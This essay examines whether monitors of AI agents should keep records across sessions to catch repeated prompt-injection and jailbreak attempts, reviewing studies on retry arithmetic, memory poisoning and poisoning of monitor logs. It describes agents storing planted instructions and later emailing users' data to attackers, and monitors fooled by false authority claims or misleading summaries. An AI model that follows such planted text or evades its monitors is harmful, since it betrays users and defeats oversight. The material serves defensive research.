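# Should monitors of AI agents remember across episodes to catch adversarial probing?

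## Agents, episodes and monitors, and the argument for remembering

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Companies use agents to answer email, edit code and work through files, often without a person checking each step. Many agents begin every task without any record of earlier ones. Most monitors that check agents for misuse also evaluate each session separately and carry nothing over to the next. An attacker who fails on Monday can try again on Tuesday against the same agent and monitor, neither of which has any record of the first attempt. Researchers and AI companies have begun to ask whether monitors should keep records across sessions to detect repeated attempts, and whether the benefit would justify the false alarms and loss of privacy.

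### An agent for email and files

Suppose a company of 400 people gives each employee an agent for email and files. One employee asks her agent to find the latest contract with a supplier and draft an answer to the supplier's question. The agent searches the mailbox, opens two files, writes a draft and stops. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each turn of the loop, the model reads some text and picks a tool, and the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the text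 for the next turn.

The context is the text available to the model when it acts. In the example, it contains the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, the supplier's email and the contract. The employee may see only part of it. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, its coding agent, the context includes material that never appears in the user's terminal. Anyone who can email the employee can also add text to the context. If that text contains instructions meant to redirect the agent, security researchers call it prompt injection.

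An episode is one run of the agent, from an empty or reset context to the end of its task. The employee knows it as a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, and information from earlier sessions carries over only through files that the software loads at the start.

Part of the reason is that language models are inherently stateless, as *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes them. Nothing that happens in one call stays in the model for the next, so the software has to supply any history again as text. Models have more difficulty with longer histories. The usual model architecture relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so a context ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs. Anthropic reports that all models recall information less accurately as the context fills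 up, though some decline more gradually than others.

A clean start also makes an agent easier to reason about. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that if an agent resets after each task, its designer can check safety one episode at a time, by confirming that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. That check is no longer enough once old state can shape new actions, because a stale note can override fresh evidence and one user's private details can turn up in another user's session.

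A monitor is a separate system that scores the agent's inputs or actions and can allow, restrict, block or report them. Suppose the company's monitor gives every proposed action a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and holds back anything above a threshold. On Monday an outsider emails an employee with hidden instructions to forward the payroll file. The agent starts to comply, and the monitor blocks the action. On Tuesday a reworded version arrives from a new address. A stateless monitor uses only the current request or session, so Monday's attempt has no effect on how it scores Tuesday's. A stateful monitor can also check a query store, which is a record of past requests or of features computed from them, including those from Monday's attempt.

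Stateless monitors are still the norm, at least for the decision to block. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that most language-model services rely on defences that judge only the current request. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also call safety filters "largely stateless", but they mean that the filters don't track intent across the turns of a single conversation. Their own system, which they call stateful, keeps a running summary of the user's intent from one turn to the next. This helps against an attacker who approaches the goal gradually within one chat, but the summary doesn't carry over to other conversations, so DeepContext is still stateless across sessions.

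### Three places to keep a memory

"Memory" in this debate can mean three different things, and people who disagree about it are sometimes talking about different ones.

Agent memory is information the agent stores in one episode and reads in a later one. The email agent might note that the employee likes short replies. In Claude Code, the model can write itself notes based on the user's corrections, and the software loads the notes at the start of the next session.

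A monitor can instead keep a record for each account, as OpenAI already does in a simple form. According to its developer guide, *Safety checks*, OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI sends it an error and a warning, then cuts off its access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Developers can attach a stable identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organisation.

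A tally like this retains very little about what each user was doing. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm to defraud advertisers, and one request is not enough to tell which. Their system at Anthropic therefore condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens and then summarises the summaries, usually for one user at a time, so that human reviewers can look at the pattern. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a more selective record, which kept up to 30 of each user's prompts that had scored as most harmful. A language model then judged the user from the whole collection.

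The third possibility is a record of all traffic, whoever sent it. Anthropic's Clio system summarises and groups interactions across many users to find patterns of use. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a version that works as requests arrive. It represents the meaning of each new request as a list of numbers, groups the request with similar ones from other accounts, and calls a language-model judge when one request looks suspicious enough or enough suspicion has built up across a group.

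The difference matters for the company's outsider, who has no account. If he emails a different employee each day for 20 days, a record organised by employee shows 20 people with one odd email each. A record of all the company's traffic has the 20 emails in one place, though someone or something still has to notice that they are related.

Whether an agent keeps state between episodes is a separate choice from whether its monitor does. A developer can build an agent on OpenAI's models that starts every task from an empty context, while OpenAI counts suspicious activity across the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes organisation-wide thresholds for suspicious activity on its most capable cybersecurity models. The thresholds apply even to customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI adds checks on individual requests. In other cases, the agent keeps state and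 its monitor does not. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store an outsider's instruction in one session and act on it in another, after the original text is gone. A monitor limited to the later session can examine only an ordinary task and perhaps a stored rule, with no sign of where the rule came from.

### Recall and false-positive rate

Any claim that one monitor is better than another rests on two numbers. Recall is the share of real attacks that the monitor catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests, sessions or users that it wrongly flags. Here are invented counts for a month of the company's email agent:

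| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack sessions | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate per session is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Because attacks are rare, only 15 of the 115 alarms are real, even with a false-positive rate this low. The company could lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but it would also flag more harmless sessions, so a comparison between two monitors means little unless it holds recall or the false-positive rate fixed. In one test, Brown and colleagues used 100 harmless conversations for every attacking one. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor over all traffic reached 65.8% recall, and the best stateless monitor reached 55%.

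The unit being counted also matters. That test counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of the campaign's harmful requests, and counted a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it. Sun and colleagues instead count single requests, and they allow a monitor to block at most 1% of the harmless requests that ask for the same things as an attacker's. This limit is looser than it may seem, because at that rate someone who made 50 such requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent.

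Figures from live services seldom allow either calculation. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but this is not a false-positive rate, because the figures omit the total number of harmless accounts and people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned.

### The argument for remembering

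The argument for a stateful monitor has five premises. The first four are about whether it would work, and the fifth is about whether it would be worth having.

1. Attackers gain from trying again. If Tuesday's email has no better chance than Monday's, a record of Monday is of little use. Retrying helps when verdicts vary from one attempt to the next, or when each refusal tells the attacker something about what will pass, and Sun and colleagues find large gains for simulated attackers who learn in this way. A sceptic would answer that the real fault then lies in the single verdict, and that the defender should spend the money on a monitor that gets Monday's email and all its variants right the first time.

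2. The monitor can remember without spoiling the agent's clean start. Nothing in the engineering seems to forbid it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores the log of everything that happened in a session outside the model's context window, so a monitor could in principle read such a log while the next episode starts empty. But attackers wrote part of what is in the log, and a monitor that is itself a language model may be open to the same planted instructions that the clean start was supposed to keep away from the agent.

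3. Attempts can be recognised as belonging together. The monitor needs linkage, meaning evidence that two requests come from the same actor or serve the same purpose. A shared login is one kind and similar wording another. Linkage matters most against decomposition, where the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, so that there may be no failed attempt to find. Here the hardest objection comes from Sun and colleagues, who prove that when an attacker spreads the pieces over accounts with nothing to connect them, the service's records can be identical to those of unrelated customers.

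4. The defender can act on this in time and with tolerable false alarms. A link discovered on Friday does not bring back a payroll file that left on Wednesday, so the record has to inform the verdict while the attack is still under way. It also has to do so amid thousands of ordinary sessions, some of which will resemble an attack by chance. Against this premise stands the arithmetic of rare events: with so few attackers among so many users, even an accurate monitor may spend most of its alarms on innocent people, and a longer record gives it more innocent coincidences to be suspicious about.

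5. The privacy cost is worth paying. The company's query store would hold whatever 400 people ask their agents to do, including questions about salaries, sick leave and their managers. NIST asked developers and researchers directly whether monitoring the environments where agents work raises legal or privacy problems. The obvious complaint is that the store covers everyone in order to catch a few, and that once it exists it can leak or serve purposes that nobody agreed to.

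How much the argument relies on each premise depends on where the memory is kept. If the monitor keeps a separate record for each account, it can link requests mainly by login and need not compare one person's requests with another's. But an attacker can open a second account, and OpenAI tells developers that its blocks on individual users work only if the developers stop blocked people from doing so. A monitor that keeps one record of all traffic does not depend on the login, but it has to infer from content and timing that requests from seemingly unrelated users belong together, which makes mistakes more likely. It also needs everybody's requests, or something computed from them, in one store.

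## What probing is and why repeated attempts pay

Probing means making repeated attempts against a system and using the outcomes of earlier attempts to choose the next one. An attacker here is anyone who wants a result that the system's operator does not allow them to have. An attacker who simply resends Monday's email on Tuesday is not probing.

An attacker can make very little use of earlier outcomes. Best-of-N jailbreaking, a method from December 2024, sends random variations of a forbidden request until one gets through, so it uses each failure only as a signal to try again. A more careful attacker reads the refusal, guesses which rule triggered it and rewrites the request to avoid that rule.

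### What counts as probing

Probing differs from gradual escalation inside one conversation. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of multi-turn attack. Some attackers spread a harmful goal over many innocent-looking turns, so the intent appears only in the conversation as a whole. Others make a complete attempt in every turn and revise it after each answer, and only this second kind is probing. Li and colleagues study it within a single dialogue, where the model still has the earlier refusals in its context. The model loses that advantage if the attacker opens a new session for each attempt.

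An attacker can probe to find out which pieces of a split task pass the monitor. Splitting a task this way, called decomposition, isn't probing in itself, because it need not involve any failed attempt.

Honest retrying is harder to separate from probing. Suppose a developer wants a script that checks his own website for weak passwords. The agent refuses, and he rephrases the request thirty times. If the operator's rules allow such scripts, he is trying to get past a mistake, and the log contains about thirty false positives and no attack. If the rules forbid them and he knows it, he is probing, even if he plans to use the script harmlessly. The text in the log could be identical in both cases. A monitor that detects repetition therefore flags people who aren't attackers, including some who retried because the monitor had wrongly flagged them.

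Security testers deliberately do what attackers do, and a monitor can't tell from the requests whether they have permission, because anyone can write "I am a tester". The operator therefore needs a register of authorised testers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes verification programmes through which organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the version of the model that the company doesn't offer to everyone. An operator can't distinguish a tester who forgot to register from an attacker, so blocking the tester is reasonable, provided he can register quickly and get his access back.

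An attacker who tries once a week is also probing, since the definition sets no time limit. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, he has a 41% chance of getting through within a year. A monitor that deletes its records after a day never holds two of his attempts at once. But the target changes while he waits. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about two months after Fable 5.1, and what he learned about the older model may not apply to the newer one.

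### The arithmetic of trying again

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 1%, this comes to about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. If *p* falls to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, so 1,000 attempts give him 63%. Whether that stops him depends on how much time and money an attempt takes, and an automated attempt may take very little of either.

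The formula also shows how much memory could help. If a monitor recognises the attacker and blocks him after ten attempts, his chance of success at *p* = 1% stays at 10% instead of climbing to 63% or 95%. The monitor gets this benefit by reducing *n*, without having to judge any single request better.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose 100 companies each have an email agent, and an attack works 1% of the time on average. If it has a 1% chance at every company, at least one of 100 attempts against the same company will succeed 63% of the time. But if it always works at one company and never at the other 99, an attacker who picks a company at random and tries 100 times has a 1% chance, the same as if he had tried once. Real systems fall somewhere in between. If *p* differs between targets but stays fixed for each one, applying the formula to the average *p* overestimates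 the chance that repeated attempts succeed.

Learning from failed attempts, by contrast, raises an attacker's chance of success, and he can learn something even from a bare allow-or-block answer. If his attempts have chances *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ of succeeding, he fails overall only if every one fails, so his chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). An attacker who starts at 1% and gains 0.1 percentage points from every failure has about a 53% chance of succeeding within 30 attempts, compared with 26% for one who learns nothing.

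### What the measurements show

Several recent tests report how often attacks succeed by number of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model in September 2026, uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker with 1, 10 or 15 attempts gets at least one prompt injection through. Gray Swan chose 1,804 injections that had worked well across different models, covering 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen.

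For longer series of attempts, we have to use results from older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for up to 100 attempts. VentureBeat reported figures for up to 200 attempts from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, in a test where the agent used a graphical interface. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

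| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts measured | Formula for that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | not reported | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

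The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the older models against the newer ones. Within each row, the attacker's success rate rises with more attempts, but by less than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at ten attempts (38%, against a measured 34%) but far too high at 100. We would expect this if attacks succeed early in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. The benefit of retrying also depends on the attack surface. In a coding test, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts.

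These numbers cover only one developer's models, which are fairly resistant to attack. On the newer benchmark, according to Anthropic, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the most resistant model from any other company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the rest. But a 2026 VentureBeat comparison of safety documents lists only Anthropic as reporting how success grows with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta offered no such breakdown.

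A harsher test in the Fable 5.1 system card bears on the sceptic's reply to premise 1, that the money should go into a better single verdict. Gray Swan built an automated attacker called Shade and trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade against newer models, with 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. Against Opus 5, a stronger version of Shade succeeded in 91% of attempts. Anthropic then switched on detectors that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and the rate fell to 18%. The detectors cut the success rate per attempt by four fifths, but Shade still got through at least once in all 40 scenarios, as it had without them.

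To hold an attacker with 200 independent attempts to a 1% overall chance of success, a defender would need a *p* of about one in 20,000. Some defenders come close. In Anthropic's browser test, which gave the attacker ten attempts in each of 110 environments, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the product's strongest safeguards on. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts, and warns that this guarantees nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach. Even without a more sophisticated approach, an attacker might succeed by continuing to try, because zero successes in 6,000 independent attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a *p* of 0.05%. At that rate, another 6,000 attempts would very probably include a success.

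Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive, because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets so many tries. It argues that real attackers don't know the target system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But the second point assumes that somebody is connecting the attempts. A stateless monitor is no more likely to catch the two-hundredth attempt than the first, unless the later attempt is easier to spot.

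It is less clear how much human attackers learn as they go. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user in its final reply. Participants could read the agent's response and try again as often as they liked before submitting an attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

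For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, whereas they should have come faster as the competition went on if people were steadily learning. A few models had steeper stretches, which Dziemian and colleagues link to someone finding an effective strategy and reusing it. The overall trend is a poor measure of any one person's progress because it mixes beginners with experts, and participants could switch to another model or scenario at any time. Still, it provides little evidence that human attackers improve quickly with every refusal. Sun and colleagues found large gains from learning, but their attackers were simulated. Plain repetition is a better basis for premise 1 because the measurements for it are much stronger.

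### Attempts by users and attempts planted by outsiders

So far "the attacker" has meant either a user or an outsider. A user who attacks an agent types the requests himself, from his own account, and can read the answers. An outsider plants text in an email or on a web page and waits for somebody's agent to read it. The attempt then runs in the victim's session, under the victim's login.

The outsider can make many attempts at once. As Anthropic points out, he doesn't have to pick a target, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises them. At *p* = 0.1% per inbox, a thousand independent attempts would give him a 63% chance of at least one success. But copies of the same text are far from independent. When Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had broken a Claude or GPT model and reran them on the same model, at least half worked again. So a text tends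 either to fail in nearly every inbox or to succeed in many. His chance of at least one success is therefore lower than 63%, but the damage when he does succeed is much greater.

He usually gets less feedback than a user does, because he can't read the agent's refusal and may find out only whether the payroll file arrived. The people in the competition had an easier job because they could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the competition's success rates as an upper bound for a single-turn attack.

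A monitor that keeps a separate record for each account splits planted attempts among the victims' records, as it did with the outsider who emailed 20 employees. If one employee received many of the emails, the alarms would count against her account, and a system that suspends accounts after repeated alarms would lock her out. An outsider could even trigger the suspension on purpose.

The attempts share a sender, a site or similar text, so the monitor has to keep its record by one of these. Counting by site is convenient because a web page stays at one address while many agents visit it. A sender's address is easier to change. Text is harder to replace if the attacker wants to keep using wording that works. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 successful attacks by one participant that followed a single template with small changes and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.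 They found the group by searching for similar texts, so the result doesn't show how many successful attacks had no near-copy.

### Attacks prepared offline

All of this assumes that the attacker probes the system he wants to break, but he may not need to. He can practise on another model until he has an attack that works, then use it once on the real target. The monitor's records would then contain only the successful attempt.

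Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries to protect image classifiers. Many attacks submit long series of slightly altered images, which a history can expose. But an attacker can also train a substitute classifier, find an altered image that fools it and send only that image to the real service. This works surprisingly often, though not always. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their detector cannot catch this attack even in principle, because there is no series to find. They recommend pairing the detector with a separate defence that makes the classifier itself harder to fool.

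For agents, success depends heavily on which model the attacker practises on, and an attacker who wants to break a strong model needs to practise on a strong one. Dziemian and colleagues took up to 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and tried them on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model and one of the easier targets, never worked on Opus 4.5.

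This limits the objection, because an attacker can practise without leaving a record only if he runs the model on his own hardware. In the competition, the downloadable models were among the weaker ones, so practising on them was poor preparation for attacking the strongest ones. That may change as downloadable models become more robust. If an attacker practises on a company's hosted model instead, the company could have a record of his probing. The business whose email agent he attacks next would not have access to that record, so the model's developer is better placed to catch him than the agent's developer.

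Practising on a company's older models can also help against its newer ones, though unevenly. Shade had trained that way, and its stronger version succeeded in 12.8% of attempts against the Fable 5.1 service with the detectors on. But that service passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a safety classifier flags them. In the run without detectors, every success came from Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Attacks did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves.

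Even a well-prepared attacker may need more than one live attempt. If each attempt has a 12.8% chance of success and attempts are independent, he has a 75% chance of succeeding within ten. A monitor that recognised him after the first failure would remove most of that chance. At 91%, Shade's success rate against Opus 5 without the detectors, the first attempt usually succeeds, so only a better verdict on that attempt would help.

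## Clean agents and remembering monitors

Premise 2 is that the monitor can keep records of earlier attempts while the agent starts every episode with no memory of earlier ones. Whether that arrangement makes sense depends on how much forgetting protects the agent, and on whether remembering would expose the monitor to the same dangers.

### What a clean start protects

Suppose an outsider emails the company's agent and persuades it to copy all future payroll messages to him. If the agent keeps no notes between episodes, the instruction disappears when the episode ends. If it writes the instruction into its notes, it may keep following the instruction for months.

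*When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in 2025 on an agent built with Amazon's Bedrock service. Hidden text on a web page got into the summary that the software writes at the end of each session. In the next session, the software loaded that summary into the agent's instructions, and the agent sent the user's conversation history to an outside server. Unit 42 had left Amazon's optional safeguards off, and Amazon replied that its prompt-attack filter effectively protects against this.

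A clean start doesn't help if the hostile text is still where the agent first found it. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, planted a false compliance rule in a document collection and let agents save it to memory. When Leong removed the tool for recalling saved facts, GPT-5.1 searched the collection again, found the rule and sent data to the attacker in 74 of 99 runs. When Leong also removed document search, it sent data in none of 285 runs. So the operator has to remove the malicious document or email as well as reset the context.

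Forgetting also keeps one person's details out of another person's task. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes research that traced leaks between users to a shared memory where searches returned other people's entries. But a developer can get much of the same protection by giving each user a separate store, as Unit 42 did in its demonstration. The risk of leaks is therefore a reason to avoid shared memory more than memory in general.

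Someone investigating why an agent forwarded a file also has less to reconstruct if the agent started clean. With memory, the cause may be a note from weeks earlier, and Ding and colleagues point out that auditors can only guess which note it was if the software didn't record where each one came from. Even small amounts of unrecorded state can make a run harder to reproduce. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the documented settings restored, 42 of the replays matched the originals. When they reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 did.

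The model itself is another source of randomness, and a clean start doesn't remove it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that saves every response from the model and its tools, then uses the saved responses in a replay.

### What forgetting costs

An agent without memory has an obvious drawback, which is that users have to repeat themselves. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated email assistant with and without memory on seven kinds of task, which differed in whether they needed memory, the inbox or the ability to send email. Without memory, the assistant's average success rate was 18% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14% with GPT-5-mini. With memory, it averaged between 62% and 99%, depending on the model and the type of memory. The researchers chose these tasks to represent the use of an assistant that has a memory, so an agent that does self-contained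 jobs, such as summarising a single document, would lose much less without one.

Forgetting also weakens security. The agent cannot spot repeated attempts, and it loses any safety rule a user gave it. If an employee tells it never to send payroll files outside the company, that rule is gone by the next task unless the company puts it in the agent's standing instructions.

### What agents do with planted memories

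The *Trojan Hippo* study also measured the danger of letting an assistant remember. An attacker sent the assistant one malicious email, which it read during an ordinary task. After 100 harmless sessions, the user brought up a sensitive subject such as tax or health. The attack succeeded if the assistant then emailed the user's details to the attacker. An automated search had refined each attack on a training case, and the test used four new cases for each of five subjects.

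| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% |
| List that the agent edits | 85% | 15% |
| Facts that a second model extracts | 80% | 85% |
| Search over old conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Recent conversations kept in full | 100% | 60% |

An attack can occasionally succeed without memory, perhaps because the email stays in the inbox and the assistant can open it again. The differences between types of memory are rough. When Piet and colleagues shuffled the harmless conversations in 20 further trials, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for search and 33 for full conversations.

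They tried four defences. Storing only the user's own messages, or storing nothing from sessions in which the assistant had opened the inbox, cut the attack success rate to 10% or less. Limiting the length of each memory was less effective, and it made no difference with Gemini's editable list. The strictest defence let the assistant remember anything, but blocked it from sending email in any session where it had opened the inbox or loaded a memory derived from it. No attack succeeded, but the assistant could no longer read an email and answer it.

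A planted memory does harm only if the agent stores the instruction and later acts on it. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) measured these steps separately, using 66 attacks on a personal assistant. In 30, the attacker tried to add a job to the agent's schedule, which the agent carries out with no user present. In the other 36, the attacker tried to add an instruction to a memory file that the software loads in every session. Each stored instruction then had five fresh sessions in which to take effect.

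Across five models, the agents stored 123 of 330 planted instructions. They acted on 95 of those in the first session afterwards and on 91 in the fifth, so the risk hardly declined. GPT-5.4 stored only four of its 66 but acted on all four, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stored 35. Xu and colleagues tested defences on the other three models. The table shows how many of the 66 instructions each of those three stored, and how many of the stored instructions it acted on at least once.

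| Model | No defence | Warning in the agent's instructions | Stored text labelled untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52 stored, 44 acted on | 59 stored, 51 acted on | 37 stored, 32 acted on |
| GLM-5 | 21 stored, 16 acted on | 2 stored, 1 acted on | 14 stored, 8 acted on |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 stored, 11 acted on | none stored | 2 stored, 2 acted on |

When the defences helped, it was mainly by making agents less willing to store the instruction. Once the instruction was in memory, a label did little to stop agents from acting on it. The warning also lowered Claude's score on the user's legitimate tasks from 87.9% to 78.6%. In a third test, Xu and colleagues told agents they could inspect and delete suspicious entries, but no agent deleted one. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), another study of planted memories, leaves open how well deletion or review by the user would work.

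The memory file tests repeated the same relevant request in every later session. A real user's requests would vary more and so would trigger a stored instruction less often.

An agent that stores an instruction without acting on it may not have had the chance to act. Leong tested 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save them, which made storage more likely than an ordinary email would. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to draft a status email. Eighteen of the models sent something to the attacker in at least some runs.

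GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never included the attacker in an email, although each had stored his address in most of its 40 runs. But they sent almost no email, because the user had asked only for a draft and supplied no content. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

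Labels also failed in a separate test, where Leong marked the recalled rule as "not validated" and GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini still followed it in all 50 runs each. An explicit ban on following rules from memory stopped GPT-5.1 every time but never stopped GPT-4.1-mini.

Two other benchmarks support this. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) found that poisoning affected all five memory systems they tested, though to very different degrees. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that agents that mostly resist an attack within one request can still be vulnerable when the attack takes effect in a later one. These results are a strong reason to keep outsiders' text out of an agent's memory, but a weaker reason to have no memory at all, because preferences the user typed herself carry much less risk.

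### One hostile note in three stores

The monitor's records may contain the same hostile text. For example, an email on Monday might falsely say that the security team has approved the sender, and ask for the payroll file. What happens on Tuesday may depend on whether the false claim was recorded in the agent's memory, a monitor's store of raw text, or a monitor's store of counts and scores.

If the note is stored in the agent's memory, the agent retrieves it along with its own notes. The agent also has the tools to open the payroll file and send it, and the experiments above suggest that it may well do so.

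In the raw-text store, the monitor retrieves Monday's email to help it judge Tuesday's. The monitor has no tool for sending files, so Monday's email can't make it leak anything directly. But the email could lead the monitor to treat the sender as trustworthy and allow the agent's action.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this kind of attack on GPT-4o-mini acting as a security analyst reading logs. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never got the model to classify a malicious entry as benign. False claims of authority did so 68% of the time, or 15% when the prompt marked the log fields as untrusted data. The model was more vulnerable when writing summaries. Text that imitated the log's formatting led it to omit or downplay the attack 96% of the time, and 38% of the time when it had to choose from fixed templates.

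GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and the logs were synthetic, so a current monitor may do much better. The result for summaries is still concerning for monitors that condense past sessions into text, as Sumers and colleagues' system does, because a misleading summary could affect every later verdict that draws on it.

With the store of counts and scores, Tuesday's monitor sees only that this sender has one earlier email, with a suspicion score of 0.9. The store doesn't keep Monday's wording, so that wording can't sway Tuesday's monitor. The note could influence the record only when a model first scored it. If it fooled that model, the store might contain a score of 0.1, and Tuesday's monitor would be no better off than a stateless one.

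The outcomes differ because the agent rereads the note as guidance and can send files, while the text monitor rereads it as evidence and can only change a verdict. The numerical monitor never rereads it. So the agent can start each episode without memory while the monitor remembers earlier ones, and this is safest when the monitor stores only computed values.

Numbers can be manipulated in a different way. *MemForm* (2026) found that even valid records can distort an agent's later behaviour, depending on which ones the software keeps and the order it combines them in. Something similar can happen to a monitor. If it averages a sender's scores, he can send 19 harmless emails that score 0.05 each before one that scores 0.9, and his average will be only 0.09. A count of emails scoring above 0.8 would still include the last one. If the monitor stores only the latest 30 messages, he can push out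 a suspicious one by sending 30 harmless ones.

Numbers also leave out detail that the monitor may need. The monitor can't tell from two scores of 0.9 for different addresses whether the emails were versions of the same attack. Human reviewers will want the original text to check whether an alarm was right. The company could keep the originals in an archive that only investigators can open and give the automated monitor only values computed from them, though keeping the originals would reduce privacy somewhat.

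A monitor can avoid some hostile text if it isn't shown tool results, where planted text usually arrives. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and a separate detector screens the tool results. Records made from the classifier's inputs would contain little of an outsider's text, apart from anything the agent had copied into a tool call.

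### When suspicion falls on the wrong person

False records can also make a monitor too suspicious, and in one experiment this was the greater danger. In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that learns from attacks. Each record describes a type of attack and similar requests that the guard should allow. They then tested it against an attacker who could write false records directly into the store, at a poisoning rate of 20%.

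The guard missed 2.1% of attacks with or without records designed to get harmful requests through, but records designed to block innocent requests raised wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 32.1%. When Choi and colleagues gave unvetted records a tenth of the normal weight, wrongful refusals fell back to 10.8%. But a genuine record of a new attack also gets little weight until somebody has checked it. Choi and colleagues didn't test an attacker who also knew the guard's prompt.

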